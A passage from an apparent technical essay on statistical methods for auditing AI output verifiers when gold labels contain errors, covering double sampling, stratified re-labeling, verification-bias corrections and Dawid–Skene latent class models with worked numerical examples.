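The share also depends on the verifier. With the same gold labels, a perfect verifier would flag exactly the 200 wrong ones, and the share would be 100%. A verifier with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 1,966 labels, mostly because of its own mistakes, and only 8% of them would be wrong. The adjudicator in the VeriCUA audit confirmed 63% of the flags, compared with 23.8% for cybersecurity benchmarks, but this difference doesn't mean that computer-use benchmarks have worse labels.

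Dividing the errors found by the total number of labels is more informative. If the third judge is right, the result is a minimum for the overall error rate:

| Audit | Flagged labels checked | Found wrong | Share of checked labels | Minimum share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running audit, independent errors | 526 | 193 | 37% | 1.9% |
| Running audit, shared wrong acceptances | 447 | 114 | 25% | 1.1% |
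| Sun and colleagues, recorded attempts | 81 | 51 | 63% | 6.3% |
| Berriche and colleagues | 998 | 238 | 23.8% | 0.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Fyan's disagreements | 58 | 29 | 50% | 9.7% |

The true error rate is 2.0% in both versions of the running audit. The minimum is therefore nearly exact when errors are independent, but little more than half the true rate when the verifier makes the same wrong acceptances as the gold labels. For the Lean statements, the full re-check changed 18.7% of the labels, almost twice the minimum of 9.7%. This comparison isn't possible for the computer-use and cybersecurity benchmarks, because nobody re-checked the labels where there was no disagreement.

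## Double-sampling designs for measuring gold-label error

An auditor can find errors shared by the verifier and the gold labels by re-labeling a random sample of all the outputs, whereas re-checking only the disagreements misses them. Statisticians call this *double sampling*. Every output gets a cheap label that is sometimes wrong, and a random subsample also gets a better one. In a verifier audit, the gold label is the cheap one, and the better label might come from an expert who solves the problem from scratch or from a much fuller test suite. We first assume that the better label is always right.

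### Tenenbein's estimator

Tenenbein proposed this design in 1970 for estimating a proportion. His estimator measures, within each gold-label class, the share of re-labeled outputs that are truly correct, and applies that share to the whole class:

π = g × c₁ + (1 − g) × c₀

Here g is the share of all outputs with the gold label "correct", c₁ is the share of re-labeled outputs in that class that are truly correct, and c₀ is the same share for the class labeled "incorrect". In the running audit, a random subsample of 1,000 would contain about 596 outputs labeled "correct", of which 588 are truly correct, and 404 labeled "incorrect", of which 12 are truly correct. The estimated share of all outputs that are truly correct is 0.596 × 588/596 + 0.404 × 12/404, or 60%.

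Swensen (1988), in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*, applied the estimator to Norwegian employment statistics. Administrative registers gave a cheap classification of the whole population, and a quarterly interview survey gave a better one for a sample. For large samples the variance is

π(1 − π) × [(1 − K)/n + K/N]

where n outputs have both labels, N is the size of the whole audit, and K is the square of the correlation between the cheap and the better label. If K is 0, the cheap labels add nothing and the variance is that of n careful labels alone. If K is 1, the result is as precise as careful labels on all N outputs.

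In the running audit, K is 0.92. With 1,000 re-labels, the standard error of π is 0.64 percentage points, compared with 1.55 points if the auditor ignored the gold labels. Reaching 0.64 points without the gold labels would take about 5,800 careful labels. Cheap labels help less when K is lower. In three constructed examples, Swensen set K to 0.40, 0.51 and 0.77. With a very large register and no overlap between successive surveys, the variance of an estimated change over time fell to 60%, 49% and 23% of what the survey alone would give.

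The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget between gold and careful labels. If a careful label costs r times as much as a gold label, the variance is lowest when n/N = √[(1 − K)/(rK)]. For K = 0.92 and r = 50, this means re-labeling about one output in 24.

### The cost of simple random re-labeling

The share of correct outputs was never the difficult quantity, since the uncorrected gold labels already put it at 59.6%. The verifier's false-positive rate is much harder. One way to get it is to estimate the gold false-reject rate from the subsample and then use the correction for known error rates. To measure a rate a to within h, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

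1.96² × a(1 − a) / h²

truly correct outputs. For a = 2% and h = half a percentage point, that is about 3,000. Only 60% of the outputs are correct, so a simple random sample would have to contain about 5,000, half of the entire audit.

With the smaller sample of 1,000 truly correct outputs considered earlier, uncertainty about the gold false-reject rate adds a standard error of 0.65 points to the corrected false-positive rate, twice the 0.31 points from the audit's own sampling. The two standard errors would be equal with a sample of about 4,300.

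If the re-labeled outputs come from the audit itself, the auditor can skip the correction and apply Tenenbein's method to the audit table, which has four cells, one for each combination of verdict and gold label. The auditor multiplies the number of outputs in each cell by the share of its re-labeled outputs that the better label marks as incorrect. Adding the results for the two cells where the verifier accepted the outputs gives the estimated number of false positives. This doesn't require the verifier and the gold labels to err independently, because the better label shows how often they are wrong together.

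It is also more precise. With 1,000 random re-labels, the false-positive rate for the audited outputs has a standard error of about 0.41 points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 153 outputs that the verifier accepts and the gold labels mark as incorrect. A simple random sample includes only about 15 of them, compared with 559 accepted outputs labeled "correct" and 389 rejected outputs labeled "incorrect".

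### Re-labeling by cell

The auditor can spend the same 1,000 labels better by sampling each cell at its own rate. Suppose the auditor re-labels all 153 outputs in the small cell and draws random samples from the other three. Each re-labeled output then gets a weight, the inverse of its probability of selection. If the auditor checks 100 of 373 outputs, for example, each stands for 3.73. The results would typically look like this:

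| Verdict and gold label | Outputs | Re-labeled | Weight | Found incorrect | Estimated incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, "correct" | 5,587 | 600 | 9.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted, "incorrect" | 153 | 153 | 1 | 39 | 39 |
| Rejected, "correct" | 373 | 100 | 3.73 | 21 | 78 |
| Rejected, "incorrect" | 3,887 | 147 | 26.4 | 147 | 3,887 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | | 207 | 4,004 |

The estimated false-positive rate is 39 / 4,004, or 1.0%. The accepted cells contain an estimated 5,701 correct outputs and the rejected cells 295, so estimated recall is 95.1%. Without the weights, the auditor would compute a false-positive rate of 39 / 207, or 19%, because the auditor deliberately sampled the small cell at a much higher rate than the others.

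The cell in the first row may still contain errors, even though the sample found none. If 0.5% of its outputs were incorrect, 600 random draws would all be clean only about 5% of the time. This is an instance of the *rule of three*, under which the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n clean draws is about 3/n. The cell has 5,587 outputs, so it could contain up to about 28 hidden false positives, enough to add 0.7 points to the false-positive rate. The auditor should therefore report an estimate of 1.0% with an upper limit of about 1.7%. Halving the 0.7-point allowance for hidden errors would take 1,200 clean draws. Reducing it to 0.1 points, or four outputs, would take about 2,500, nearly half of the cell.

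These limits apply to the 10,000 audited outputs. The verifier's rate on new outputs of the same kind has a further uncertainty of about 0.3 points in either direction, which would remain even if every gold label were correct.

The limit of 28 holds only if the sample is drawn at random. Choi and colleagues, who audit outputs to estimate a model's accuracy, separate what the revealed labels establish on their own from what the sampling design adds. The 600 clean labels alone are compatible with all 4,987 unchecked outputs in the cell being wrong, and an auditor who picked 600 outputs that looked easy to check could not rule that out.

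The design also works when the verifier accepts all 80 incorrect outputs that the gold labels wrongly pass. In this case, re-checking only the disagreements gave a false-positive rate of 1.0% instead of 3.0%. With this overlap, the first cell contains 5,666 outputs, including those 80, and 600 draws would find about eight of them. The chance of finding none is below one in 5,000. Finding eight would give an estimated false-positive rate of 2.9%, with a wide interval of about 1.8% to 4.6%. So 600 draws are enough to detect an overlap of this size but not to measure it precisely.

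### Neyman allocation

In 1934, Jerzy Neyman gave the standard rule for dividing a sample between groups. The number of draws from each group should be proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation within it. If a share p of the group has some yes-or-no property, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)], which is largest when half the members have the property and zero when all or none do.

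For the count of false positives in the running audit, the rule assigns equal numbers of re-labels to the two accepted cells, even though one is 36 times the size of the other. The large cell has 5,587 outputs and a standard deviation of 0.012, and the small one has 153 outputs and a standard deviation of 0.44, so size times standard deviation is 67 for both. The rejected cells hardly matter for the false-positive rate, because their errors affect only its denominator. With 1,000 labels for the false-positive rate alone, the auditor would check all 153 outputs in the small cell and use nearly all the rest on the large one. For recall, the rule assigns nearly all the re-labels to the two rejected cells, again in equal numbers. The design in the table is a compromise that favours the false-positive rate.

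The auditor doesn't know the standard deviations in advance. A pilot sample can estimate them, but if it finds no errors in a cell, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the allocation rule would assign that cell no more draws. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, avoids this by using the rule of three as a floor for the estimated error rate. If 100 pilot draws from the large accepted cell had no errors, the auditor would plan as if 3% of the cell were wrong. Its product would then be about 950 instead of zero, and it would get 14 times as many draws as the small cell.

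An auditor can also revise the sampling plan after every label. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) do this in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* with a method called ATLAS, which they tested on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. Before each expert review, ATLAS predicts how likely errors are in each group and favours groups with many unchecked records and uncertain labels. It also gives every other group some chance of selection, so wrong predictions cannot exclude any of them. Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

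Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee if the auditor checks the result after every label and stops when it seems precise enough. The intervals in ATLAS remain valid whenever the auditor stops. ATLAS needed a median of 603 reviews to measure the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, against 4,154 for a fixed random sample with a comparable guarantee. A normal approximation needed 1,481, but it used the true variance, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Two points is too coarse for a verifier with a false-positive rate of 1%, so auditing one would require a tighter target and more labels.

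### Selective checking and the Begg–Greenes correction

Medical studies often confirm the diagnosis for some groups of patients more than others without planning to. For example, doctors order a biopsy for most people with a positive screening test and for few with a negative one. If researchers then calculate accuracy from the biopsied patients alone, they overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity, an error called *verification bias*.

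Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, gives an example with 1,000 people, 100 of them diseased, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Suppose doctors check all 170 positives but only 83 of the 830 negatives. They find 80 diseased people among the positives and 2 among the negatives, so sensitivity appears to be 80 / 82, or 98%. Of the 171 people they find healthy, 81 tested negative, so specificity appears to be 47%.

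Begg and Greenes published the usual correction in 1983. It assumes that the checked patients with a given test result are representative of everyone with that result. In the terms of a verifier audit, if the verifier accepts V of N outputs, and the share that is correct is p₁ among the checked acceptances and p₀ among the checked rejections,

corrected recall = V p₁ / [V p₁ + (N − V) p₀]

In Alonzo's example, the 2 diseased people among the 83 checked negatives represent 20 among all 830, so sensitivity returns to 80/100. Precision needs no correction because it uses only the accepted outputs. The change can be drastic in real data. Alonzo describes a study of a heart test in which doctors verified 62.5% of the positive results and 6.9% of the negative ones. Correcting the estimates from verified patients lowered sensitivity from 74.1% to 24.0% and raised specificity from 65.0% to 94.4%.

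*Begg–Greenes* weighting extends to cases where several test results influence which items are checked. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this for three screening tests. With the verdict and the gold label as two tests, the method becomes the four-cell calculation above. In a planned audit, the weights come from the design. If the checking has already happened, the auditor has to assume that, within each cell, the choice of outputs to check was unrelated to whether they were correct. We。ighting can't correct the sample if a team inspected only acceptances that looked suspicious.

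Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues, in *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, used the Begg–Greenes formulas to work out how many test positives and test negatives to check. They point out that most of the possible savings come from checking fewer of the numerous negatives. But thin checking has a price, as Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, showed with 500 invented patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans, and the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on how many cancers turn up there:

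| Cancers found in 40 normal scans | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected sensitivity | 57% | 63% | 69% | 77% | 87% | 100% |

Published studies have the same weakness. One study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer screening reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases among the patients it checked. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have lowered this to 70%. In their simulations with 10% of patients checked, nominal 95% intervals for a summary measure of accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time.

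The design for the running audit is less fragile because it checks more of the large accepted cell. One incorrect output among the 600 would raise the estimated false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.2%. Still, the auditor should report the upper limit along with the estimate, because an interval computed from zero observed errors would have no width.

### Blind reviews of machine-made labels

Ding and Wu (2026) used a design of this kind in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* to check labels from a language model. CyberGym is a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce known software vulnerabilities. In two separate rounds, the model judged whether the materials for each of 1,507 tasks described the same defect. Its judgments matched in both rounds for 1,400 tasks. Experts settled the other 107, and then reviewers who couldn't see the labels re-examined a stratified sample of 90 from the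 1,400.

The sample contained 40 of the 1,134 tasks labeled consistent and 50 of the 266 labeled inconsistent. The review changed two labels, both among the 25 tasks sampled from a group of 149. Weighted by group size, the estimated error rate is (149 / 1,400) × (2 / 25), or 0.85%, which is about 12 tasks. The unweighted rate, 2 / 90 or 2.2%, is more than twice as high because the sample drew more heavily from groups where mistakes were expected. The 40 tasks sampled from the largest group contained no label errors, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 7.5% in that group, or 85 tasks. Ding and Wu therefore do not treat 0.85% as an upper limit.

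Farahat audited a language model's labels for 35,618 job advertisements, which marked whether each job was remote. About 95% of the jobs that the model called remote were remote, but judged by the employers' own entries, the model had missed 55% of remote jobs. The audit therefore covered both classes, with 650 advertisements in total. The largest stratum held 28,500 advertisements that the model had not marked as remote and that contained no keyword for remote work. None of the 336 audited there was remote, which put the upper limit on the stratum's share of remote jobs at 0.9%. The limit had been 3.3% with an earlier, smaller sample, in which each advertisement represented about 300.

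The readers in this audit worked without seeing the salaries, because the study was about pay. One person had first read 200 of the advertisements with salaries visible, and in that reading their judgements of which jobs were remote varied with pay about three times as steeply as in a later blind reading. The difference is only suggestive in a sample of this size, and a language model reading the same advertisements showed no such effect. For a verifier audit, blinding means hiding the verdict, the gold label and the cell, and shuffling the outputs from all four cells together. A reviewer who received the 153 apparent false positives as a batch would know that the verifier had accepted every one.

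However, blinding can remove too much. Farahat first deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, which also removed the information about remote work from 6% to 12% of the advertisements. Hiding only the pay amounts solved the problem.

### A repeat of the same label

Many projects ask a second annotator of the same kind instead of paying for a better label. If two annotators are each wrong on 2% of outputs and their errors are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%, of outputs. An auditor who sees that disagreement rate, and assumes that both annotators have the same error rate on correct and incorrect outputs, can solve for the 2%. Walter and Irwig describe a similar proposal by Chinn and Burney, in which the only unknowns are the prevalence and one common accuracy.

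The verifier's corrected false-positive rate depends strongly on the assumption of equal error rates. If each annotator marks 59.6% of outputs as correct, the same 3.9% disagreement would arise from a false-reject rate of 3.3% and no false accepts, or from a false-accept rate of 4.9% and no false rejects. The audit table rules out false-reject rates above 2.7%, but over the remaining range the corrected false-positive rate runs from 3.8% down to zero. Duplicate annotation alone therefore leaves the false-positive rate almost as uncertain as before.

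Shared mistakes make the estimate too low. Suppose each annotator is still wrong on 2% of outputs, but half of those mistakes are shared because both annotators rely on the same faulty answer key. They now disagree on only 2% of outputs, and the auditor would infer an error rate of 1%. If they shared all their mistakes, they would never disagree. Ding and Wu note that agreement between rounds on their own 1,400 agreed labels doesn't measure accuracy, because the same model with the same instructions can make the same mistake twice.

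Treating the second annotator's labels as the truth doesn't help either. If the repeat labels are wrong on 2% of outputs, independently of everything else, the weighted stratified design would on average estimate a false-positive rate of 3.8%, the same rate the original gold labels gave. Repeat labels are useful for finding carelessness, and three or more independent labels per output make latent class models possible. But to correct the false-positive rate with a single extra label, that label must be considerably more accurate than the first.

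### When the better label is wrong too

The better label can also be wrong. If its errors are independent of the verifier's, the formulas for apparent rates apply to it directly. In the running audit, the verifier's measured false-positive rate would be 1.1% if the better label were wrong on 0.1% of outputs, and 1.7% if it were wrong on 0.5%. Reducing the gold error rate from 2% to 0.5% removes three quarters of the bias but still leaves the measured rate 70% too high.

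Most of this remaining error arises in the large accepted cell. If the better label wrongly rejects 0.5% of correct outputs, it will mark about three of the 600 draws there as incorrect, and weighting will turn those three into 28 spurious false positives. Three outputs are few enough for the auditor to investigate thoroughly, for instance by looking for an input on which the program fails or a line where the proof breaks. But checking only the apparent errors can only lower the estimated number of false positives, just as re-checking only the disagreements can only favour the verifier. A random sample of the draws that the better label marked correct should therefore get the same scrutiny.

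Recent audits have added a small third layer of checking. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, the web-searching checker re-examined disputed answer keys, and two people then reviewed 50 of its decisions, drawn from all four kinds of outcome. They confirmed 46, found two to be mistakes, and couldn't settle the other two from the evidence. With 50 cases, the 95% interval for the share of confirmed decisions is 81% to 97%. In Farahat's audit, a person re-read 38 randomly chosen advertisements that the model reader had not judged remote and overturned none of those judgements, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%. An auditor could use Tenenbein's estimator again at each layer, but the layers get smaller, and the smallest one limits the precision of the result.

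The sequence has to end with a label that the auditor accepts as the definition of correctness. Swensen describes the result of double sampling as the proportion defined by the more accurate instrument. Norway's registers differed from its survey partly because they defined employment differently, and more careful data entry would not have removed that difference. The choice of instrument can also reverse which source appears to be wrong. In Farahat's study, the language model marked several hundred jobs as remote that employers had not marked as remote. The text of the advertisements supported the model in 86% of these cases.

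Some advertisements gave no information about where the work took place. Farahat calculated the results twice, once using the employer's entry for these jobs and once counting them all as not remote, and the estimated pay gap hardly changed. A verifier auditor can treat undecidable outputs the same way, counting them first as correct and then as incorrect. In the large accepted cell, each undecidable output represents 9.3 outputs, so three among the 600 would make the two false-positive rates differ by 0.7 points.

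## Latent class models and the Dawid–Skene method

A *latent class model* can be used when nobody can supply the labels that double sampling requires, which the auditor must accept as the truth. The auditor collects verdicts on the same outputs from several fallible raters, including the verifier and the gold labels, and assumes that each output belongs to one of two hidden classes. The auditor then uses the pattern of agreement among the raters to estimate the size of each class and how often each rater errs in it.

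The method assumes conditional independence, which means that the raters' errors are unrelated once true correctness is fixed. Under this assumption, raters can agree more often than chance only because their ratings all depend on true correctness, so strong agreement is evidence of accuracy. If the raters also agree for some other reason, the estimates are wrong.

### Counting cells and parameters

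Two raters in one population fill four cells, only three of them free, so the correction for known error rates had to take two of the five unknowns from outside the data. Adding raters or groups of outputs adds free cells faster than it adds unknowns. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives the general count for r raters and s populations. There are s(2ʳ − 1) free cells and, if each rater has the same error rates in every population, 2r + s unknowns.

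| Design | Free cells | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two raters, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three raters, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four raters, one population | 15 | 9 |

The first design fails in practice as well as in theory. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*, a study of 93 wound specimens, fitted a latent class model to two tests. The estimates depended on the software's starting values, and the researchers didn't interpret them.

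### Two raters and two populations

Hui and Walter showed how to solve the second design. Suppose half of the 10,000 outputs in the running audit come from easy prompts, where 90% of outputs are correct, and half from hard prompts, where 30% are. For each half, the auditor knows how often the verifier accepts, how often the gold label is "correct", and how often both happen. If the error rates are the same in both halves, all three figures change linearly with the share of correct outputs. The two halves therefore give two points on a line, which the auditor can extend in both directions.

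One end of the line is a population with no correct outputs, and the other is a population with nothing else. The auditor can find the ends because the raters are independent within a single class, so the share that both accept must equal the product of their separate acceptance rates. Only two points on the line satisfy this condition:

| | Hard half | Easy half | All incorrect | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
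| Verifier accepts | 29.2% | 85.6% | 1% | 95% |
| Gold label "correct" | 30.8% | 88.4% | 2% | 98% |
| Both | 27.9% | 83.8% | 0.02% | 93.1% |

The last two columns contain the verifier's false-positive rate and recall, and the same rates for the gold labels.

The method assumes that the two populations differ in their share of correct outputs, that each rater's error rates are the same in both, and that the raters err independently given the true label. Each of these assumptions can fail for verifiers.

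If an auditor splits one set of prompts at random, both halves have the same share of correct outputs, so there is no line to extend. A small difference between the shares makes the estimate imprecise. With shares of 90% and 30%, the estimated false-positive rate has a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points. With 65% and 55%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, which is more than the rate itself.

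The obvious remedy is to choose prompts of very different difficulty, but difficulty also tends to change the error rates. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a verifier that rejected far more correct responses to hard problems than to easy ones, which would badly violate the second premise. Much smaller differences can also distort the estimates. If the gold labels wrongly reject 1.5% of correct outputs on easy prompts and 3.5% on hard ones, which is still 2% overall, the Hui–Walter estimate of the verifier's false-positive rate is 1.9% instead of 1%. If they wrongly reject 2.5% on easy prompts and 0.5% on hard ones, the estimate is 0.1%. An auditor could instead keep the prompts fixed and compare a weak model with a strong one, but the stronger model's mistakes may be harder to catch.

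Independence fails whenever the verifier and the gold labels rely on the same answer key. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections, respectively. Among 362 patients from the sanatorium study with culture-proven tuberculosis, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates agree well with these figures, but the comparison doesn't test the false-positive rates.

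Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, apply the method to machine-learning classifiers. When there is only one population, they create two by clustering the data. Clusters with different shares of positives may also have different error rates, so the assumption of equal error rates across populations may still fail. They also propose a goodness-of-fit test for conditional independence. With two raters and two populations, however, the model has six parameters and the data have six free cells, so the model normally fits exactly and the test can't detect a violation.

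Estimating a very low false-positive rate requires very large samples, even when the model's assumptions hold. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* plans a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test and considers a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 50,000 samples from two populations, the estimate would be uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points, four times the rate itself.

### Three raters and one population

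A third rater removes the need for a second population. In the running audit, this rater could be a language model from another family. We assume it has a recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of 10%, and errors that are independent of those of the verifier and the gold labels. The verifier (V), the gold labels (G) and the third rater (T) accept 57.4%, 59.6% and 58.0% of the outputs, respectively.

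The covariance of two raters is the share of outputs that both accept minus the product of their acceptance rates. For V and G it is 0.5587 − 0.574 × 0.596 = 0.2166. The other two are 0.1805 for V and T, and 0.1843 for G and T. Under conditional independence, true correctness is the only thing that connects two raters, and

covariance of V and G = π(1 − π) × J of V × J of G

where π is the share of correct outputs and J is Youden's J. Multiplying the two covariances that involve the verifier and dividing by the third cancels the other raters:

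0.2166 × 0.1805 / 0.1843 = 0.2121 = π(1 − π) × (J of V)²

The auditor still has to separate π from J, and this takes the *third central moment*. For each output, the auditor subtracts each rater's acceptance rate from its verdict (1 or 0), multiplies the three differences, and averages the products over all outputs. The result is −0.0347, and in theory it equals π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) times the product of the three J values. Squaring it and dividing by the product of the three covariances cancels every J:

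0.0347² / (0.2166 × 0.1805 × 0.1843) = 0.167 = (1 − 2π)² / [π(1 − π)]

Since (1 − 2π)² = 1 − 4π(1 − π), this gives π(1 − π) = 1 / 4.167 = 0.24, so π is either 40% or 60%. The third moment is negative, which means that 1 − 2π is negative if the raters are better than chance. The share of correct outputs is therefore 60%. The verifier's J is √(0.2121 / 0.24) = 0.94, and its two rates follow from its acceptance rate:

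recall = 0.574 + 0.4 × 0.94 = 95%

false-positive rate = 0.574 − 0.6 × 0.94 = 1%

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived an equivalent solution for three medical tests. They said they had no intuitive explanation for why the estimated prevalence depends only on how the three-way association compares with the pairwise associations. One explanation is that the ratio between them is the skewness of true correctness. A yes-or-no variable with more ones than zeros has a long tail on the low side, and its skewness depends only on its share of ones, which is the prevalence.

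With 10,000 outputs, the standard error of the verifier's estimated false-positive rate is about 0.20 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. This is narrower than the 0.4% to 1.6% interval from the correction with known gold error rates, because the third rater adds evidence about every output. However, the narrower interval depends on the stronger assumption that all three raters err independently.

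### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The moment solution is convenient for three raters who each judge every output. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a more general method, originally for errors in patient records. It handles any number of raters, more than two categories, and raters who judge only some of the items. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM) to search for the parameter values that make the observed verdicts most probable, alternating between estimating the true classes and estimating the error rates.

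1. Give every output a starting probability of being correct, for example 1 if most raters accept it and 0 otherwise.
2. Estimate π as the average of these probabilities. Estimate each rater's recall and false-positive rate as in an ordinary audit, counting an output with probability 0.8 as 0.8 of a correct output and 0.2 of an incorrect one. This is the maximisation step, or M-step.
3. Use Bayes' rule with these rates to compute a new probability for every output. This is the expectation step, or E-step.
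4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In the running audit, the majority vote of the three raters classifies 5,965.8 outputs as correct and 4,034.2 as incorrect. The verifier accepts 46.7 of the incorrect outputs, so the first M-step estimates its false-positive rate as 46.7 / 4,034.2, or 1.16%, and its recall as 95.4%. The same step estimates that 59.7% of outputs are correct. It estimates a recall of 98.2% and a false-positive rate of 2.5% for the gold labels, and 90.6% and 9.8% for the third rater.

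Now take the 46.7 outputs that only the verifier accepts. The probability that an output is correct and gets this pattern of verdicts is

0.597 × 0.954 × 0.0179 × 0.0938 = 0.00095

where the last two factors are the rates at which the gold labels and the third rater reject correct outputs. The probability that an output is incorrect and gets the same pattern is

0.403 × 0.0116 × 0.975 × 0.902 = 0.0041

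The new probability that such an output is correct is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.0041), or about 19%. The E-step repeats this for the other seven patterns:

| Accepted by | Outputs | Majority vote | Probability correct after one E-step | True share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5,027.5 | correct | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Verifier and gold | 559.3 | correct | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Verifier and third rater | 106.5 | correct | 95.4% | 96.3% |
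| Verifier only | 46.7 | incorrect | 18.8% | 24.4% |
| Gold and third rater | 272.5 | correct | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Gold only | 100.7 | incorrect | 21.8% | 29.2% |
| Third rater only | 393.5 | incorrect | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| None | 3,493.3 | incorrect | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The next M-step adds up these probabilities. It gives an expected 44.0 incorrect outputs among those the verifier accepted and 4,015.0 in the whole audit, so the verifier's estimated false-positive rate falls to 1.10%. Another round gives 1.05%, and further rounds approach the true 1%. Most of the improvement came from adding the third rater's vote, which lowered the estimate from 3.8% to 1.16% before the algorithm weighted any votes by reliability. This improvement depends on the third rater being independent.

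### Label swapping, starting values and small samples

The auditor can't determine from the data which class is which. The audit table would look the same if 40% of the outputs were correct and the verifier accepted 1% of the correct ones and 95% of the incorrect ones. Every latent class solution has a counterpart with the two classes exchanged, an ambiguity called *label swapping*. In the moment solution, it appears as the choice between 40% and 60% for the share of correct outputs.

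Outside knowledge normally resolves this ambiguity. Hui and Walter suggest requiring that the standard test be better than chance. With many raters, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, assume that more than half of the raters are better than chance. This is usually safe for a verifier audit, but less safe for a set of incorrect outputs that a model has learned to get accepted.

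The solution EM finds depends on its starting values. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the intended solution, and reversing every vote leads to the same solution with the two classes swapped. If the auditor gives all outputs the same starting probability, each rater's estimated acceptance rate is the same in both classes, so the next E-step returns the same probabilities and the estimates never change. Jaffe and colleagues point out that EM is guaranteed to reach only a local maximum, though Dawid and Skene called it a slow but sure way to the estimates. Because a local maximum may not be the best solution, an auditor should run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Jaffe and colleagues' method extends the covariance and third-moment calculation to many raters, and they suggest using its result as a starting point for EM.

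Small samples cause a further problem when errors are rare. In a random sample of 300 outputs from the running audit, the standard error of the verifier's false-positive rate would be about 1.1 percentage points. In about a quarter of such samples, the verifier would never be the only rater to accept an output. Starting from the majority vote would then set its false-positive rate to zero. The next E-step would treat every output the verifier accepted as certainly correct, so the estimate would stay at zero in every later iteration. Starting from the share of raters who accept each output prevents this, as does a weak prior on the error rates. However, a better start doesn't make up for a lack of false positives in the sample.

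Rating scales make the shortage worse because, on a five-point scale, the Dawid–Skene model has a table of 25 cells to estimate for each judge. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, combined the scores of five language-model judges on news summaries and measured the rank correlation with human ratings. On all 1,600 summaries, the correlation was 0.555 for Dawid–Skene and 0.521 for a plain average. On random subsets of 50, the correlations were 0.529 and 0.526, respectively, and across 30 randomly chosen panels the plain average was slightly better with subsets of this size. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the model estimates only two rates per rater, so it needs fewer outputs, provided that errors aren't too rare.

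### Why matching counts are not enough

A model needs at least as many free cells as parameters to be identified, but meeting this condition doesn't guarantee identification. The earlier random split of one prompt set has six free cells and six parameters, but the model isn't identified because the second population repeats the information in the first. In *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*, Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) say that people commonly believe the condition is sufficient, although Leo Goodman had disproved this in 1974.

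Goodman's counterexample has four raters and three hidden classes. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) explains why the model's parameters can't be identified. The model has 14 parameters and the table has 15 free cells, but changing the parameters can move the table in only 13 independent directions, so infinitely many parameter values produce the same table. An auditor with four raters could easily run into this case by adding a third class for partly correct outputs.

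Allman and colleagues use a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to show when the parameters of such models can be identified. With two classes and three accept-or-reject raters, the parameters are identified, up to label swapping, if both classes occur and no rater has a J of zero. With three classes, five raters are enough for nearly all parameter values. The exceptions have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random have probability zero of being one. They call this *generic identifiability* and consider it usually sufficient for data analysis.

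Estimates from a finite audit can still be imprecise when the model is close to an exception. If the third rater in the running audit were replaced with one that accepts 55% of correct outputs and 45% of incorrect ones, its J would be 0.1. The model would still be identified, but the standard error of the verifier's false-positive rate would rise from 0.20 to 1.6 percentage points. The auditor would learn very little about false positives despite paying for a third set of 10,000 verdicts.

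According to Duan, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Global identifiability of latent class models*, the check that Jones and colleagues used establishes only *local* identifiability, which means that no nearby parameter values produce the same table. Very different values may still produce it, as the mirror-image solution does. Duan and colleagues test for such distant solutions with Gröbner bases, an algebraic tool for solving systems of polynomial equations.

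### What the hidden class means

The calculation uses no definition of correctness, although the discussion so far has assumed that the two hidden classes are correct and incorrect outputs. It finds whatever division of the outputs would make the raters' verdicts independent within each class. Pepe and Janes object that this division may not match the condition the evaluator cares about. They argue that a diagnostic test's accuracy isn't well defined if nobody has defined the disease.

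They illustrate the danger with three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose true hearing status was known from a gold standard. The latent class model, fitted without it, went badly wrong:

| | Latent class estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Share with impaired hearing | 54% | 42% |
| Test 1: sensitivity, false-positive rate | 84%, 13% | 66%, 40% |
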